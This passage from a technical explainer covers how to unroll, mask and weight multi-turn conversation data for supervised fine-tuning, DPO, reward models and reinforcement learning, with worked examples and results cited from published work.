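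Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, put the history, the chosen reply and the rejected reply into one sequence, so the model processes the history once per pair instead of twice. A model uses *attention* to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Wang and Hegde block attention from the rejected reply to the chosen reply, so neither affects the other's probability. They also number the token positions in both replies from the end of the history, as if each reply came directly after it. These two changes keep the result the same as when the model processes each reply in its own sequence.

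If the history has $p$ tokens and each reply has $c$, the best possible speed-up is

$$\frac{2(p+c)}{p+2c}$$

assuming that training time is proportional to the number of tokens. This gives 1.09 for row 1, where there is little history to share, and 1.66 for row 4. The four rows together shrink from 6,000 tokens to 4,000, a speed-up of 1.5.

Real training runs can get close to these figures. Wang and Hegde measured a speed-up of 1.42 on Capybara, a dataset of multi-turn chats, but only 1.07 on HH-RLHF, the conversations that Anthropic released from its 2022 project. Half of the HH-RLHF examples have fewer than about 190 tokens, which is too short to use a GPU efficiently. The speed-up over ordinary DPO rose to 1.41 when both methods used *packing*, which fills each training sequence with several short examples and blocks attention between them. The faster method did no visible harm to the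 models. On another dataset, those trained with the faster method and packing scored 7.0 to 7.4 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 7.0 to 7.2 for ordinary DPO.

Sharing the history within a pair still leaves repetition between rows, since row 4 contains nearly everything in row 3. Arranging the whole labelled conversation as a tree can avoid this. The user messages and the replies that the conversation continued from form a main line of 1,200 tokens, and the four rejected replies are side branches of 250 tokens each. Each token would be processed once, for a total of 2,200 tokens and a maximum speed-up of about 2.7 times.

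*Tree Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for AI agents, whose conversations branch when, for example, they call several tools at once. The software puts all the branches into one sequence and lets each token attend only to earlier tokens on its own path back to the start. In the loss, a token that lies on $g$ of $K$ equally weighted branches gets the weight $g/K$. If a conversation splits in two after turn 2, the tokens before the split have weight 1 and those after it have weight 1/2, which gives the same loss as averaging two separate sequences.

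On recordings of a coding agent, the system trained one model 6.2 times as fast as the ordinary method and another 6.3 times as fast, close to the theoretical maximum of 6.5. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a similar technique for agents, with speed-ups of up to 40 times. Agents gain this much because they repeat far more of their context than a four-turn chat does.

Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, not DPO. The approach should work for DPO too, since the replies' log probabilities are the same, but the $g/K$ weights don't carry over directly. Those weights are meant for a loss that sums over tokens, while DPO adds up the log probabilities of each reply's tokens and then compares the two totals. All rows of a conversation also have to be in the same training step, so a team can't shuffle them independently. For ordinary chats, sharing within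 each pair and packing the results is much simpler and gives a good part of the benefit.

### When one pass is enough

Supervised fine-tuning on an ordinary chat doesn't need unrolling at all. It uses one reply per turn, and its loss is a sum over those replies:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(a_i \mid u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{i-1}, a_{i-1}, u_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the user message at turn $i$ and $a_i$ is the reply. One way to compute this is to make a row for each turn and apply the loss only to the last reply in each row. *Efficient Single-Pass Training for Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Goru, Mehta and Jain, 2025) points out that a single pass over the whole conversation, with the loss on every reply, gives the same total. In the Berlin Wall conversation, separate rows would take 300 + 600 + 900 + 1,200 = 3,000 tokens, and the single pass takes 1,200. Both apply the loss to the same 1,000 reply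 tokens.

The two methods agree because attention only goes backward. The probability of the reply at turn 2 depends on the tokens before it, so adding turns 3 and 4 afterward changes nothing. This holds only if every reply has exactly the same history in both versions. (It also applies to the sum of the losses. A trainer that averages within each row first will weight the replies differently.)

Rejected replies don't fit this arrangement. R1 isn't part of the history of any later turn, because the user never answered it. If the code placed R1 after C1 in one ordinary sequence, U2 would seem to follow two answers to the same question, and every later reply would have R1 in its context. The chosen replies in the example form a single sequence, but each rejected reply needs its own row or branch.

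### Models that delete their earlier reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer but often do not keep it for later turns. When they don't, even supervised training may need a separate row for each turn.

The cause is usually the *chat template*, a short program that turns a list of messages into the exact text the model receives. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains that the template for Qwen 3, a family of open models from Alibaba, finds the latest message from a real user. It keeps any reasoning after that message and deletes any reasoning before it. The model can therefore follow its plan through a series of tool calls, while old reasoning doesn't take up space or distract it from a new task.

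Suppose each reply in the Berlin Wall conversation comes with 500 tokens of reasoning. At turn 3, the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning and then the 250-token reply that keeps 1989. By turn 4, the template has deleted the reasoning from all three earlier turns, so the history is 950 tokens. If a developer instead joined everything the model had written, the history would be 2,450 tokens, and training would teach the model to write its summary after 1,500 tokens of earlier reasoning that won't be in its context during use.

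Some training software detects this mismatch. Thinking Machines' *Sequence Extension Property in Multi-Turn RL* explains that the company's reinforcement learning code merges turns into one example as long as each new context starts with all of the previous text, and otherwise starts a new example. Software from Prime Intellect, another AI company, also starts a new example when the earlier text no longer matches.

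The same problem comes up when an agent summarizes its own context to save space. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes an agent that replaces its working history with a short record of what it has learned. Cutting each recorded run at every replacement turned 3,173 runs with 509 replacements into 3,682 training conversations. The paper calls these cuts a correctness requirement, because a model trained on the uncut runs would learn from contexts it never receives.

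Whether a model deletes its reasoning depends on the version. Fireworks AI, a company that trains and hosts models for others, documents how its supervised training handles several families:

| Model | Reasoning from earlier user turns | Training examples per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | Deleted | One per user turn |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Kept by default | One by default |
| Kimi K2.5 | Deleted | One per user turn |
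| Kimi K2.7 Code | Kept | One |
| GLM 5.1 | Deleted by default | One per user turn, even if the developer keeps the reasoning |
| GLM 5.3 | Kept by default | One by default |
| DeepSeek V4 | Deleted unless the example declares tools | One per user turn without tools, one with tools |

In three of these families, the newer model keeps its reasoning by default, so this reason for unrolling may become less common. However, GLM 5.1's template can change the markers around an earlier reply when a new message arrives, even if the reasoning stays.

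Keeping old reasoning reduces the computation needed to train on each conversation, but it fills the context sooner. As a compromise, Thinking Machines suggests deleting old reasoning only every few turns and starting a new training example each time. If a model's old reasoning is normally deleted, the company expects the model to adapt quickly to the longer histories during reinforcement learning. Training and everyday use should follow the same rule for when to delete reasoning.

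Teams still need to unroll preference data. Fireworks AI's DPO software treats each side of a preference pair as a single example and doesn't split conversations, so a team with labels on four turns has to supply four rows itself.

### Training on all the reasoning in one pass

For supervised training there is a way to delete the reasoning and still process the conversation once. Goru, Mehta and Jain (2025), in *One-Pass to Reason*, include every reply twice. One copy follows the reasoning and counts in the loss. The other ignores the reasoning and serves as context for later turns. An attention mask, which specifies the earlier tokens that each token can use, keeps the two apart:

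| Part of a turn | Can attend to | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| User message | Earlier user messages and context copies of replies | No |
| Reasoning | The same, plus the current user message | Yes |
| Reply, training copy | The same, plus the current user message and reasoning | Yes |
| Reply, context copy | The same, plus the current user message but not the reasoning | No |

Every part can also attend to its own earlier tokens. The mask is called block-sparse because it rules out whole blocks of token pairs, which the software can then skip.

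The position numbers must also skip the reasoning, so that the context copy of the reply directly follows the user message. For example, the first user message might take positions 0 to 49, the reasoning 50 to 549 and the training copy of the reply 550 to 799. The context copy then takes positions 50 to 299, and the next user message starts at 300. Goru and colleagues prove that, with these positions and this mask, the total loss is the same as with a separate pass for each turn.

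In theory, the compute saved by using a single pass grows quickly with conversation length. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its compute grows with the square of the sequence length. A separate pass for each of $N$ turns takes on the order of $N^3$ compute in total, while a single pass takes on the order of $N^2$. But the single sequence includes a second copy of each reply, which reduces the saving. In the Berlin Wall example with reasoning, four separate rows would contain 5,000 tokens and the single sequence 4,200, only 16% fewer. At eight turns, the figures would be 14,800 and 8,400.

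The measured speed-up is also modest. Goru and colleagues tested the method on 8,797 synthetic math-tutoring conversations, with Qwen 3 models of three sizes. With packing, the single pass was 1.05 times as fast as separate passes for the smallest model, 1.21 times for the middle one and 1.22 times for the largest. The single pass used about a third more memory. The speed-up depended on the number of turns. For the middle model, training was slightly slower on conversations of one to five turns (0.93 times the speed) and 1.23 times as fast on those of eight to sixteen.

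Part of the problem is that the custom mask needs the attention program FlexAttention, which is slower than the FlashAttention-2 program used for the comparison above. When both methods ran on FlexAttention, the single pass was 1.44 to 1.54 times as fast as separate passes. A faster program that supported the mask could therefore increase the practical benefit. Without packing, the single pass was slower than separate passes on FlashAttention-2 for the two larger models.

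A compromise is to split each conversation into two chunks and process each in its own pass, with earlier turns as context. In the FlexAttention comparison, this gave a speed-up of 1.27 to 1.37 times and used less memory than the single pass. For short chats, plain unrolling is about as fast and much easier to implement correctly.

JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, used plain unrolling for only one version of its Mellum 2 model. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Thinking version, which reasons first. For the Instruct version, JetBrains discarded any reasoning in the data and trained on all the replies in a conversation at once. For the Thinking version, it trained only on the last reply and its reasoning, moving that target from turn to turn to produce up to five examples from each conversation.

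Supervised training processed about 47 billion tokens for the Instruct version and 167 billion for the Thinking version, both over three passes through the data. Unrolling explains only part of this 3.6-fold difference, since the Thinking data also contained long reasoning texts that the Instruct data left out. Kojic and colleagues also excluded conversations without reasoning from the Thinking data, which narrowed the difference. The limit of five examples is a simple way to control the computation spent on very long conversations, but it leaves some turns out of training. JetBrains used no human preference pairs at this stage, but a team that unrolls pairs could set a similar limit.

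### Checks before training

A few automatic checks catch most unrolling errors. No reply should appear in its own history. In an ordinary chat, the history for turn $t$ should contain $2t-1$ messages and end with one from the user. For turn 3, that means three user messages and two replies. A sixth message would probably be one of the replies under comparison. System instructions and tool results change the count, but the history should still end just before the model's reply begins.

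Each history should also contain complete user messages. Training software often cuts off whatever exceeds a maximum length. With a limit of 1,180 tokens, it might remove the first 20 tokens of each 1,200-token sequence in row 4, and the conversation would begin in the middle of the user's first question. If it cut from the end instead, the model would learn from unfinished replies.

When training Mellum 2, JetBrains dropped examples that were too long rather than shortening them. This is safe, but it removes late turns first, since they have the longest histories. Another option is to remove whole turns from the start of the conversation, but a later message like "I remember 1991. Are you sure?" makes little sense if the turn with the original date is gone.

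The third check is that both members of a pair have the same history, token for token. Truncating sequences to fit a length limit can break this even when the stored data are correct. Suppose the limit is 1,200 tokens and the rejected summary in row 4 has 300 tokens instead of 250. The sequence with the chosen summary just fits, but the one with the rejected summary is 50 tokens too long and loses the whole first user message. This makes the DPO loss invalid for that pair, because the $Z(x)$ term cancels only when both replies have the same history. The code should shorten the history once, leaving room for the longer reply, and then attach each reply to that shortened history.

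These comparisons have to use the tokens the model receives, because the chat template can change messages after the team has checked the text. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* documents a function that tests whether a template formats earlier messages the same way whatever comes after them. In its example, the original Qwen 3 template fails because it puts an empty pair of reasoning tags before a tool call, then drops the tags once the tool's result is added. Hugging Face supplies corrected templates for this and many other models. A failed test doesn't always mean that something is wrong in preference data, since the template may be deleting old reasoning on purpose. But whenever the test fails, the code should format each row separately instead of cutting all four out of one formatted conversation.

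Fireworks AI's supervised training software can also save the formatted examples to a file that shows where each conversation splits and which tokens count toward the loss. With or without such a tool, someone should read a few examples from the same conversation in order, including one that follows a turn where the user pushes back.

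## Masking earlier turns from the loss

Row 4 of the Berlin Wall conversation contains four replies from the model, but only the last is a training target. A *loss mask* records this as a list with a one for each token that counts in the loss and a zero for each token used only as context.

An attention mask, by contrast, controls which earlier tokens the model can attend to. If a team blocked attention to the history in row 3, the model would have to answer "Are you sure?" without the earlier turns the question refers to.

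### The masked loss

For a row of $T$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_T$, the masked next-token loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sum_{t} m_t}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if token $t$ counts and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the number of ones gives an average over the tokens that count. All the earlier tokens still appear to the right of the vertical bar, whatever their mask value. For row 3 with its chosen reply, the mask looks like this:

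| Part of the row | Positions | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| U1, asks when the Wall fell | 1–50 | 0 |
| C1, gives 1989 | 51–300 | 0 |
| U2, asks why it fell | 301–350 | 0 |
| C2, explains | 351–600 | 0 |
| U3, "I remember 1991. Are you sure?" | 601–650 | 0 |
| C3, keeps 1989 | 651–900 | 1 |

With the earlier turns masked, the loss is an average over 250 terms instead of 900. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes that training still changes how the model processes the history, because the loss on the reply depends on that processing. The model can learn to check the date it gave at turn 1 without learning to write turn 1 again. For the same reason, a bias in the earlier replies can still affect what the model learns to say next. Masking also doesn't remove the computation needed to process the history.

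Developers usually mask the user's messages too. In Raschka's example of a 1,000-token request with a 50-token answer, about 95% of the terms in an unmasked loss come from the request. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) compared three masks on transcripts of an agent doing online research. Training on all the text gave mixed results, masking the search results helped, and masking the system and user messages as well worked best overall. Leaving user messages in the loss makes sense mainly when the model has to write both sides of a conversation, for example to simulate users.

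### Why unrolled rows need the mask

Teams often use the chosen replies for supervised fine-tuning before they run DPO. If the code masks the user messages but computes the loss on every reply in every row, the model trains on C1 four times, because C1 appears in all four rows, and on C4 only once.

| Reply | Rows that contain it | Share of training without the mask | Share with only the last reply counted |
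|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 4 |
| C2 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 4 |
| C3 | 3, 4 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 4 |
| C4 | 4 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 4 |

With $N$ turns, the model trains on reply $i$ $N-i+1$ times, out of $N(N+1)/2$ for the whole conversation. In an eight-turn conversation, it trains on the first reply 8 times out of 36 and on the last reply once. This is particularly bad for a dataset meant to teach a model to handle disagreement, because the first reply gets the most weight and the user has no earlier reply to dispute at that point.

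In *Multi-Task Learning for Situated Multi-Domain End-to-End Dialogue Systems*, Kung, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a small GPT-2 model as a shopping assistant for furniture and clothes. The system they built on had computed the loss over the whole input, which gave the model more practice at predicting earlier turns than later ones. For this reason, they masked everything in the history except the current user message.

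The mask helped a little. On clothes, the model's accuracy at identifying everything the customer wanted rose from 50.9% to 51.8%, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference reply, rose from 0.133 to 0.139. On furniture, accuracy stayed at 65.5% and BLEU rose from 0.113 to 0.115. Both BLEU gains are only slightly larger than the standard deviation between training runs. Each example had just two turns of history, which limits how often any reply can repeat, so leaving out the mask should do more harm in longer conversations.

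The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter lists two common choices for conversations, counting only the final reply in the loss or counting every reply from the model, and says developers can unroll conversations under either. But unrolling and counting every reply produces the imbalance in the table. A team can avoid this by unrolling the conversation and counting only the last reply in each row, or by keeping the conversation as one row and counting all the replies.

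### Earlier replies that contain mistakes

Even a conversation that appears only once may contain replies that the model shouldn't imitate. Suppose a team picks at random which reply continues the conversation, and at turn 3 it picks the apology. At turn 4 the labeler chooses a summary that returns to 1989. If the loss on row 4 includes every reply, it trains the model to give in at turn 3 and correct itself at turn 4. Masking the earlier replies leaves only the correction as a target. The apology is then never a target in supervised training, because the target in row 3 is the reply that keeps 1989.

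Most of the evidence on masking mistakes comes from agents, where software can detect many of the errors. *SWE-Lego* (2026) describes an agent that fixes bugs in code. The researchers searched the terminal output for error messages and masked the steps that caused them from the loss, but kept those steps in the context. They didn't mask steps that reproduced a bug or ran tests, since errors are normal there. Masking improved performance by more than 2 points.

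Other teams mask more broadly. *MusaCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code for graphics chips and computes the loss only on the final turn. Failed attempts and the resulting error messages stay in the context, but the model doesn't learn to repeat the failures. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) masks part of a single reply. If the model's first answer is wrong, the mask covers that answer, and the model trains on the critique and revision that follow.

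Masking mistakes takes more work than removing every conversation that contains one, but it lets the model practice recovering from them. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a way to create this practice deliberately. The model being trained starts a task, and an expert model takes over partway through. The mask covers the first model's steps, so it learns only from the expert's continuation of a realistic history. If the first model finishes the task alone, the researchers discard the run, because the mask would cover all of it.

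Masking can't fix a bad label. If the chosen reply at turn 1 gives the wrong year, masking that reply in rows 2 to 4 stops the model from training on the error three more times, but the model will still train on it in row 1 unless the team corrects or drops that row.

### Counting every reply or only the last

When a conversation is stored as one row, computing the loss on only the last reply leaves most of the data unused. The Berlin Wall conversation has 1,000 tokens of chosen replies, and masking all but the last reply leaves 250 to train on. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) computed the loss on every reply in the conversations they used to train the Tülu models. This works well if all the replies are good enough to imitate and the chat template leaves earlier replies unchanged.

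Counting only the last reply in the loss is right for unrolled rows. It also suits conversations whose earlier replies came from a weaker or unknown model. The same applies to models whose template deletes old reasoning, such as the Thinking version in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). If a team knows which replies are good, it can count those and mask the others.

Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini (2026), in *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?*, compared two loss masks by training Llama 3.1 8B to play film characters, each with a short biography. In one version, the loss covered every token, including the biographies and both characters' lines. In the other, it covered only the final line of the character the model was playing. Each version then took part in 4,375 new dialogues. An AI judge tried to pick the character's biography out of three. As a sign of copying, the researchers also counted dialogues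 in which a rare word from a biography appeared in a character's lines.

| Measure | Every token counted | Only the final line counted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy, seeing the other character's biography and lines | 84.0% | 83.1% |
| Judge's accuracy, seeing only the other character's biography | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| Judge's accuracy, seeing only the other character's lines | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Judge's accuracy, seeing neither | 71.2% | 67.2% |
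| Character's lines share a rare word with the character's own biography | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Character's lines share a rare word with the other character's biography | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Other character's lines share a rare word with this character's biography | 2.6% | 1.9% |

Occhipinti and colleagues chose the masked version because it copied less on two of the three measures, but the evidence for it is weak. The judge did worse in three of the four conditions, and the drop from 2.9% to 2.7% is a difference of 13 dialogues between two training runs. Before any fine-tuning, the model copied from its own biography in 42% of dialogues, so fine-tuning removed nearly all the copying under either loss. The unmasked version also trained on the biographies themselves, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of masking earlier replies.

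An experiment with a different design found a benefit from training on earlier turns. *MAIGO* (2026) trains a model for conversations in which the user gives instructions piece by piece. At the middle turns, the model learns from replies it produces with a cleaned-up history. When the researchers removed the loss on those turns, accuracy in such conversations fell from 66.1% to 61.6%. Because these replies were better than the model's ordinary ones, the result supports including good middle replies in the loss, but not every reply in a raw transcript.

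Neither experiment compares unrolled rows with and without a mask on the earlier replies, which would be the most useful comparison for a team with labels on every turn. For such a team, the argument for masking depends mainly on how many times unrolling repeats the earlier replies.

When the loss counts every reply, averaging over tokens gives longer replies more weight. In a conversation with three 50-token replies and one 850-token reply, the long reply gets 85% of the weight. The *Megrez2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a loss that averages within each turn first, so that each reply gets 25%. It reports that this improved accuracy, especially in complex conversations.

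### Why the history cancels in DPO

In DPO, both the chosen and the rejected reply count, and the history doesn't. But if a developer forgets to mask the history, the plain DPO loss stays the same. The log probability of a whole sequence is the sum of two parts:

$$\log \pi(x, y) = \log \pi(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Let $h$ be the log ratio of the history, $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$, and let $a_c$ and $a_r$ be the same ratios for the chosen and rejected replies. With the mask, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $\beta(a_c - a_r)$. Without it, the expression is

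$$\beta\big[(h + a_c) - (h + a_r)\big] = \beta(a_c - a_r)$$

The history cancels for any value of $h$, so the gradient is the same with or without masking. In the earlier example, $\beta$ was 0.1, $a_c$ was 2 and $a_r$ was −3, which gave 0.5. If the history has a log ratio of 7, the unmasked version is $0.1 \times (9 - 4)$, which is also 0.5.

This assumes that the model computes the same number for both copies of the history. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can make the two differ, and so can rounding. The log probability of a 950-token history might be around −1,900, and bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, can only represent numbers of that size in steps of 8. Code that added up log probabilities in this format could lose the difference between the two replies entirely. The mask has no drawback, so it is worth using even when it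 makes no difference algebraically.

There are three cases where it does make a difference.

**Losses that divide by length.** Some variants of DPO divide each log ratio by the number of tokens, so that long replies don't get an advantage from their length. If the code also counts the $n$ tokens of history, and the replies have $n_c$ and $n_r$ tokens, the difference becomes

$$\frac{h + a_c}{n + n_c} - \frac{h + a_r}{n + n_r}$$

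and $h$ cancels only if the replies are equally long. Take row 4, with 950 tokens of history, and suppose that the chosen summary has 250 tokens and the rejected one 450. Each history token then gets a weight of 1/1,200 − 1/1,400, or about 0.00012. The whole history gets 0.11, compared with 0.21 for the chosen reply. Training would therefore push the model to reproduce the user's messages and its own old replies, with about half the total weight it gives the chosen reply. If the chosen summary were the longer one, training would push the history's probability down instead.

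Even when the replies are equally long, the extra tokens weaken the signal. In row 4 the code would divide by 1,200 instead of 250, which would make the difference between the replies 4.8 times smaller. In row 1 it would be only 1.2 times smaller, so late turns would have less influence than early ones.

**An added likelihood term.** To keep DPO from making the chosen reply less likely, some teams add the ordinary next-token loss on that reply:

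$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

Meta did this for Llama 3, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2. The added term involves only one sequence, so the history doesn't cancel. Without a mask, the model trains on every earlier reply again, and C1 gets 4 of the 10 slots, just as in supervised fine-tuning.

When people compare two whole conversations, the histories match only until the conversations split. Suppose two versions of the Berlin Wall conversation split at turn 3, one with the reply that keeps 1989 and the other with the apology. Everything up to and including U3 is the same in both, so it cancels in the DPO loss. The user's messages at turn 4 may differ, and without a mask, DPO would train the model to predict the user's message from the preferred version. The mask should exclude user messages from the loss but keep the model's replies at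 both turns 3 and 4, since the label applies to both.

If the label applies only to the final reply and the two histories differ, masking isn't enough, because their $Z(x)$ terms don't cancel. It is better to build the pair at the turn where the conversations split. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) recommends this for web agents. A checker marks each step as a pass or a fail, and the software pairs a passing action with a failing one from another attempt at the same page. Most steps in a failed attempt are usually good, so rejecting the whole attempt discourages them too. Verma cites a loss of about 6.5% in success rate from pairing whole attempts.

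### Reward models

A reward model usually has no next-token loss, so earlier turns don't need masking. The common design, shown in Lambert's *Lecture 2*, adds one layer to a language model and outputs a single score at the last token of the reply. The earlier turns affect the score as part of the input, but none of their tokens are training targets.

The equivalent mistake is to read the score at the wrong token. Lambert's code finds the last token by counting a sequence's real tokens, which works if the padding that equalizes lengths in a batch comes at the end. Suppose the padding comes first, and a 600-token sequence from row 2 is in a batch padded to 900 tokens. Position 600 is then the 300th real token, which is the end of C1. Both sequences in the pair are identical up to there, so both replies get the same score and the loss for that pair stays at 0.69. A score difference of exactly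 zero is a good reason to check the padding.

Masking matters again if the reward model makes a prediction at every token, as some models for math and code do. The loss should then include only the predictions on the reply's tokens, with the conversation history masked out.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the loss should count only tokens that the current policy has just generated. Those are its actions, and everything else is part of the situation it was acting in. A simple form of the update is

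$$\sum_{t} m_t\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the result was than expected. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a team takes the history of row 4 from its dataset and has the policy write a new summary. The loss includes the summary but not C1 to C3, because an older model wrote them and the reward for a good summary isn't evidence that they were good. If the policy instead holds the entire conversation with a simulated user during training, the loss can include all four replies because the policy wrote them, but it still excludes the simulated user's messages.

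Mask errors in reinforcement learning can also change how much each reply counts. Verma describes one in Hugging Face's training library. Under one setting, the code computed a single value for each reply but combined it with a mask that had one entry per token. This in effect multiplied the reply's advantage by its number of unmasked tokens, so a 500-token reply would have twice the influence of a 250-token reply with the same advantage. Training still ran and produced plausible results.

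### Common faults

A wrong mask rarely stops a training run, and the loss can fall while the model learns the wrong thing. Many faults come from the software's default settings. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation, the trainer computes the loss only on the completion by default when a row has separate prompt and completion fields. For a row stored as a list of messages, the developer has to turn on an option that limits the loss to the model's replies. That option includes every reply in the list, so using it on unrolled rows brings back the 4-of-10 problem, which makes separate prompt and completion fields the safer format.

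The option also needs markers in the chat template that show where each reply begins and ends. Verma found that the template for Qwen 3.5 doesn't have them. Depending on the software version, this caused either an error message or a mask of all zeros, which leaves the model nothing to train on. Hugging Face's corrected templates now include one for Qwen 3.5, but a new or modified model may have the same problem.

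**Role markers.** A chat template puts a marker before each message showing who is speaking. The application inserts the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model doesn't need to learn to write it. Raschka warns against finding replies by searching for a word like "assistant", since a user might type it. Searching for end markers can fail too. *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026) reports that Qwen 3's template removed the end marker from all but the last reply, so a standard masking tool ran past the boundaries of the replies. The researchers switched to software that creates the mask while formatting the conversation.

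In supervised fine-tuning, the loss should include the end-of-turn token, because the model learns from it when to stop. A common mistake is to use the same token for padding and then mask all padding by token ID, which also masks the real end of the reply.

DPO may need the opposite treatment. For Llama 3, Meta masked the markers at the start and end of both the chosen and rejected replies, after finding that models could otherwise repeat themselves or stop abruptly. Meta's explanation was that the markers appear in both replies, so the loss pushes their probability both up and down.

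If tool output, such as search results or web pages, counts in the loss, the model learns to write it itself. Verma warns that a web agent trained this way may invent a confirmation page instead of submitting the form. Masking tool output requires finding where it starts and ends, which can be hard. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Apertus, an open model from Swiss research institutions. The first version put tool results in plain square brackets. A tokenizer often merges a bracket with neighboring characters, and brackets appeared in hundreds of tokens in the vocabulary. Code that looked for one bracket token would miss the others, and a merged token could contain both tool output and the model's text. Apertus 1.5 therefore marks the start and end of tool output with two dedicated tokens.

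The model's own tool calls normally count toward the loss, and masking only part of a call can be harmful. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) tested two masks on a model learning from a teacher's feedback. The model wrote invalid code in 29% of its tool calls (4,424 of 15,441) when only the markers around each call were masked, compared with 0.3% (33 of 11,905) when the whole call was masked.

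### Printing the unmasked tokens

The best test for nearly all of these faults is to take a few finished rows, print the tokens that count, and read them. For row 3, the printout should contain the reply that keeps 1989, then the end marker, and nothing else. A developer can spot most errors from what is missing or extra:

| What the printout shows | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | The template has no reply markers, or truncation removed the reply |
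| C1 and C2 as well as C3 | The mask counts every reply in an unrolled row |
| The user's question about 1991 | The mask runs past the end of a reply, or the option to count only replies is off |
| The reply without its first word | The code shifts the targets by one position twice |
| The reply without its end marker | The code treats the end marker as padding |
| Search results or a web page | The mask has missed the boundaries of the tool output |

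Developers can easily shift the targets twice by mistake. A model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the targets have to be one position ahead of the inputs. Raschka notes that many training libraries already make this shift, and a developer who adds another can lose the first token of every reply.

Verma also recommends checking automatically that the mask is as long as the row, contains only zeros and ones, and includes at least one 1. Counting unmasked tokens catches some other errors. If each reply has one end marker, the four rows of the Berlin Wall conversation should have 1,004 unmasked tokens in total in supervised fine-tuning, while a mask that counts every reply in every row would give 2,510.

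A developer can also check that the model still uses the history. Changing "1989" to "1979" in C1 should change the loss on C3 but leave the list of unmasked tokens the same. If the loss doesn't change, the code has probably blocked attention to the history instead of masking it from the loss. For plain DPO, a developer can turn off dropout and compute the loss with and without the history masked. The two losses should match except for rounding. If they don't, the two replies probably have different histories.

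## How unrolled conversations distort the training data

Even when its histories and masks are correct, a dataset can misrepresent the conversations the model will have. Some of the distortion comes from unrolling, and some from how the team collected the conversations.

### Long conversations produce most of the rows

Suppose a team labels 100 conversations, of which 80 have one labeled turn each and the other 20 have ten each. Unrolling produces 80 + 200 = 280 rows, so a fifth of the conversations account for 71% of the rows. If those 20 are about programming, the model trains mostly on programming, although four out of five conversations were about something else.

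Real datasets are likely to have this problem because conversation length varies with the task. Unrolling Meta's conversations for Llama 3, for instance, would give about 2.6 times as many rows per conversation for general English as for reasoning and tool use. A team can check for this by comparing each topic's and each annotator's share of conversations with their share of rows.

The table compares three corrections for the example above, where $N$ is the number of labeled turns in a conversation.

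| Method | Rows per pass | Long conversations' share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 280 | 71% |
| At most three turns per conversation | 140 | 43% |
| One random turn per conversation | 100 | 20% |
| Every turn, weighted by $1/N$ | 280 | 20% |

With $C$ conversations, where $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss on turn $t$ of conversation $i$, the weighted loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{t=1}^{N_i}\ell_{i,t}$$

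Sampling one turn per conversation gives the same loss on average and needs far less computation, but it is noisier, and a single pass leaves out 180 paid-for labels. Drawing a new turn on each pass recovers some of them. A cap is the simplest option, provided the code picks the turns at random, because keeping the first three would remove all the late turns.

Dividing the loss by the total weight in each batch partly undoes the effect of the weights, because a batch of rows from long conversations then gets as much influence as any other. Dividing by a fixed number avoids this.

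OpenAI used the same kind of weighting for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Its labelers ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a loss that divides by the number of pairs, so a prompt with nine ranked replies counts as much as one with four, rather than six times as much. OpenAI also used at most 200 prompts from any one user.

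Equal weight per conversation isn't always the right goal, though. A deployed model writes a reply at every turn, so if long conversations are as common in use as in the dataset, the unweighted rows match the replies it will have to write. Ten labels also contain more information than one. Statisticians who analyze surveys of households or schools have a formula for this, which would give each row the weight

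$$w = \frac{1}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between rows from the same conversation. If the rows have nothing in common, $\rho$ is 0 and every row counts fully. If they are effectively copies, $\rho$ is 1 and the weight is $1/N$. With $\rho = 0.2$, the 20 long conversations would have 47% of the loss. In practice, a cap on the few longest conversations is probably enough unless the two counts show that a topic or an annotator has taken over.

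### Related rows in training and test sets

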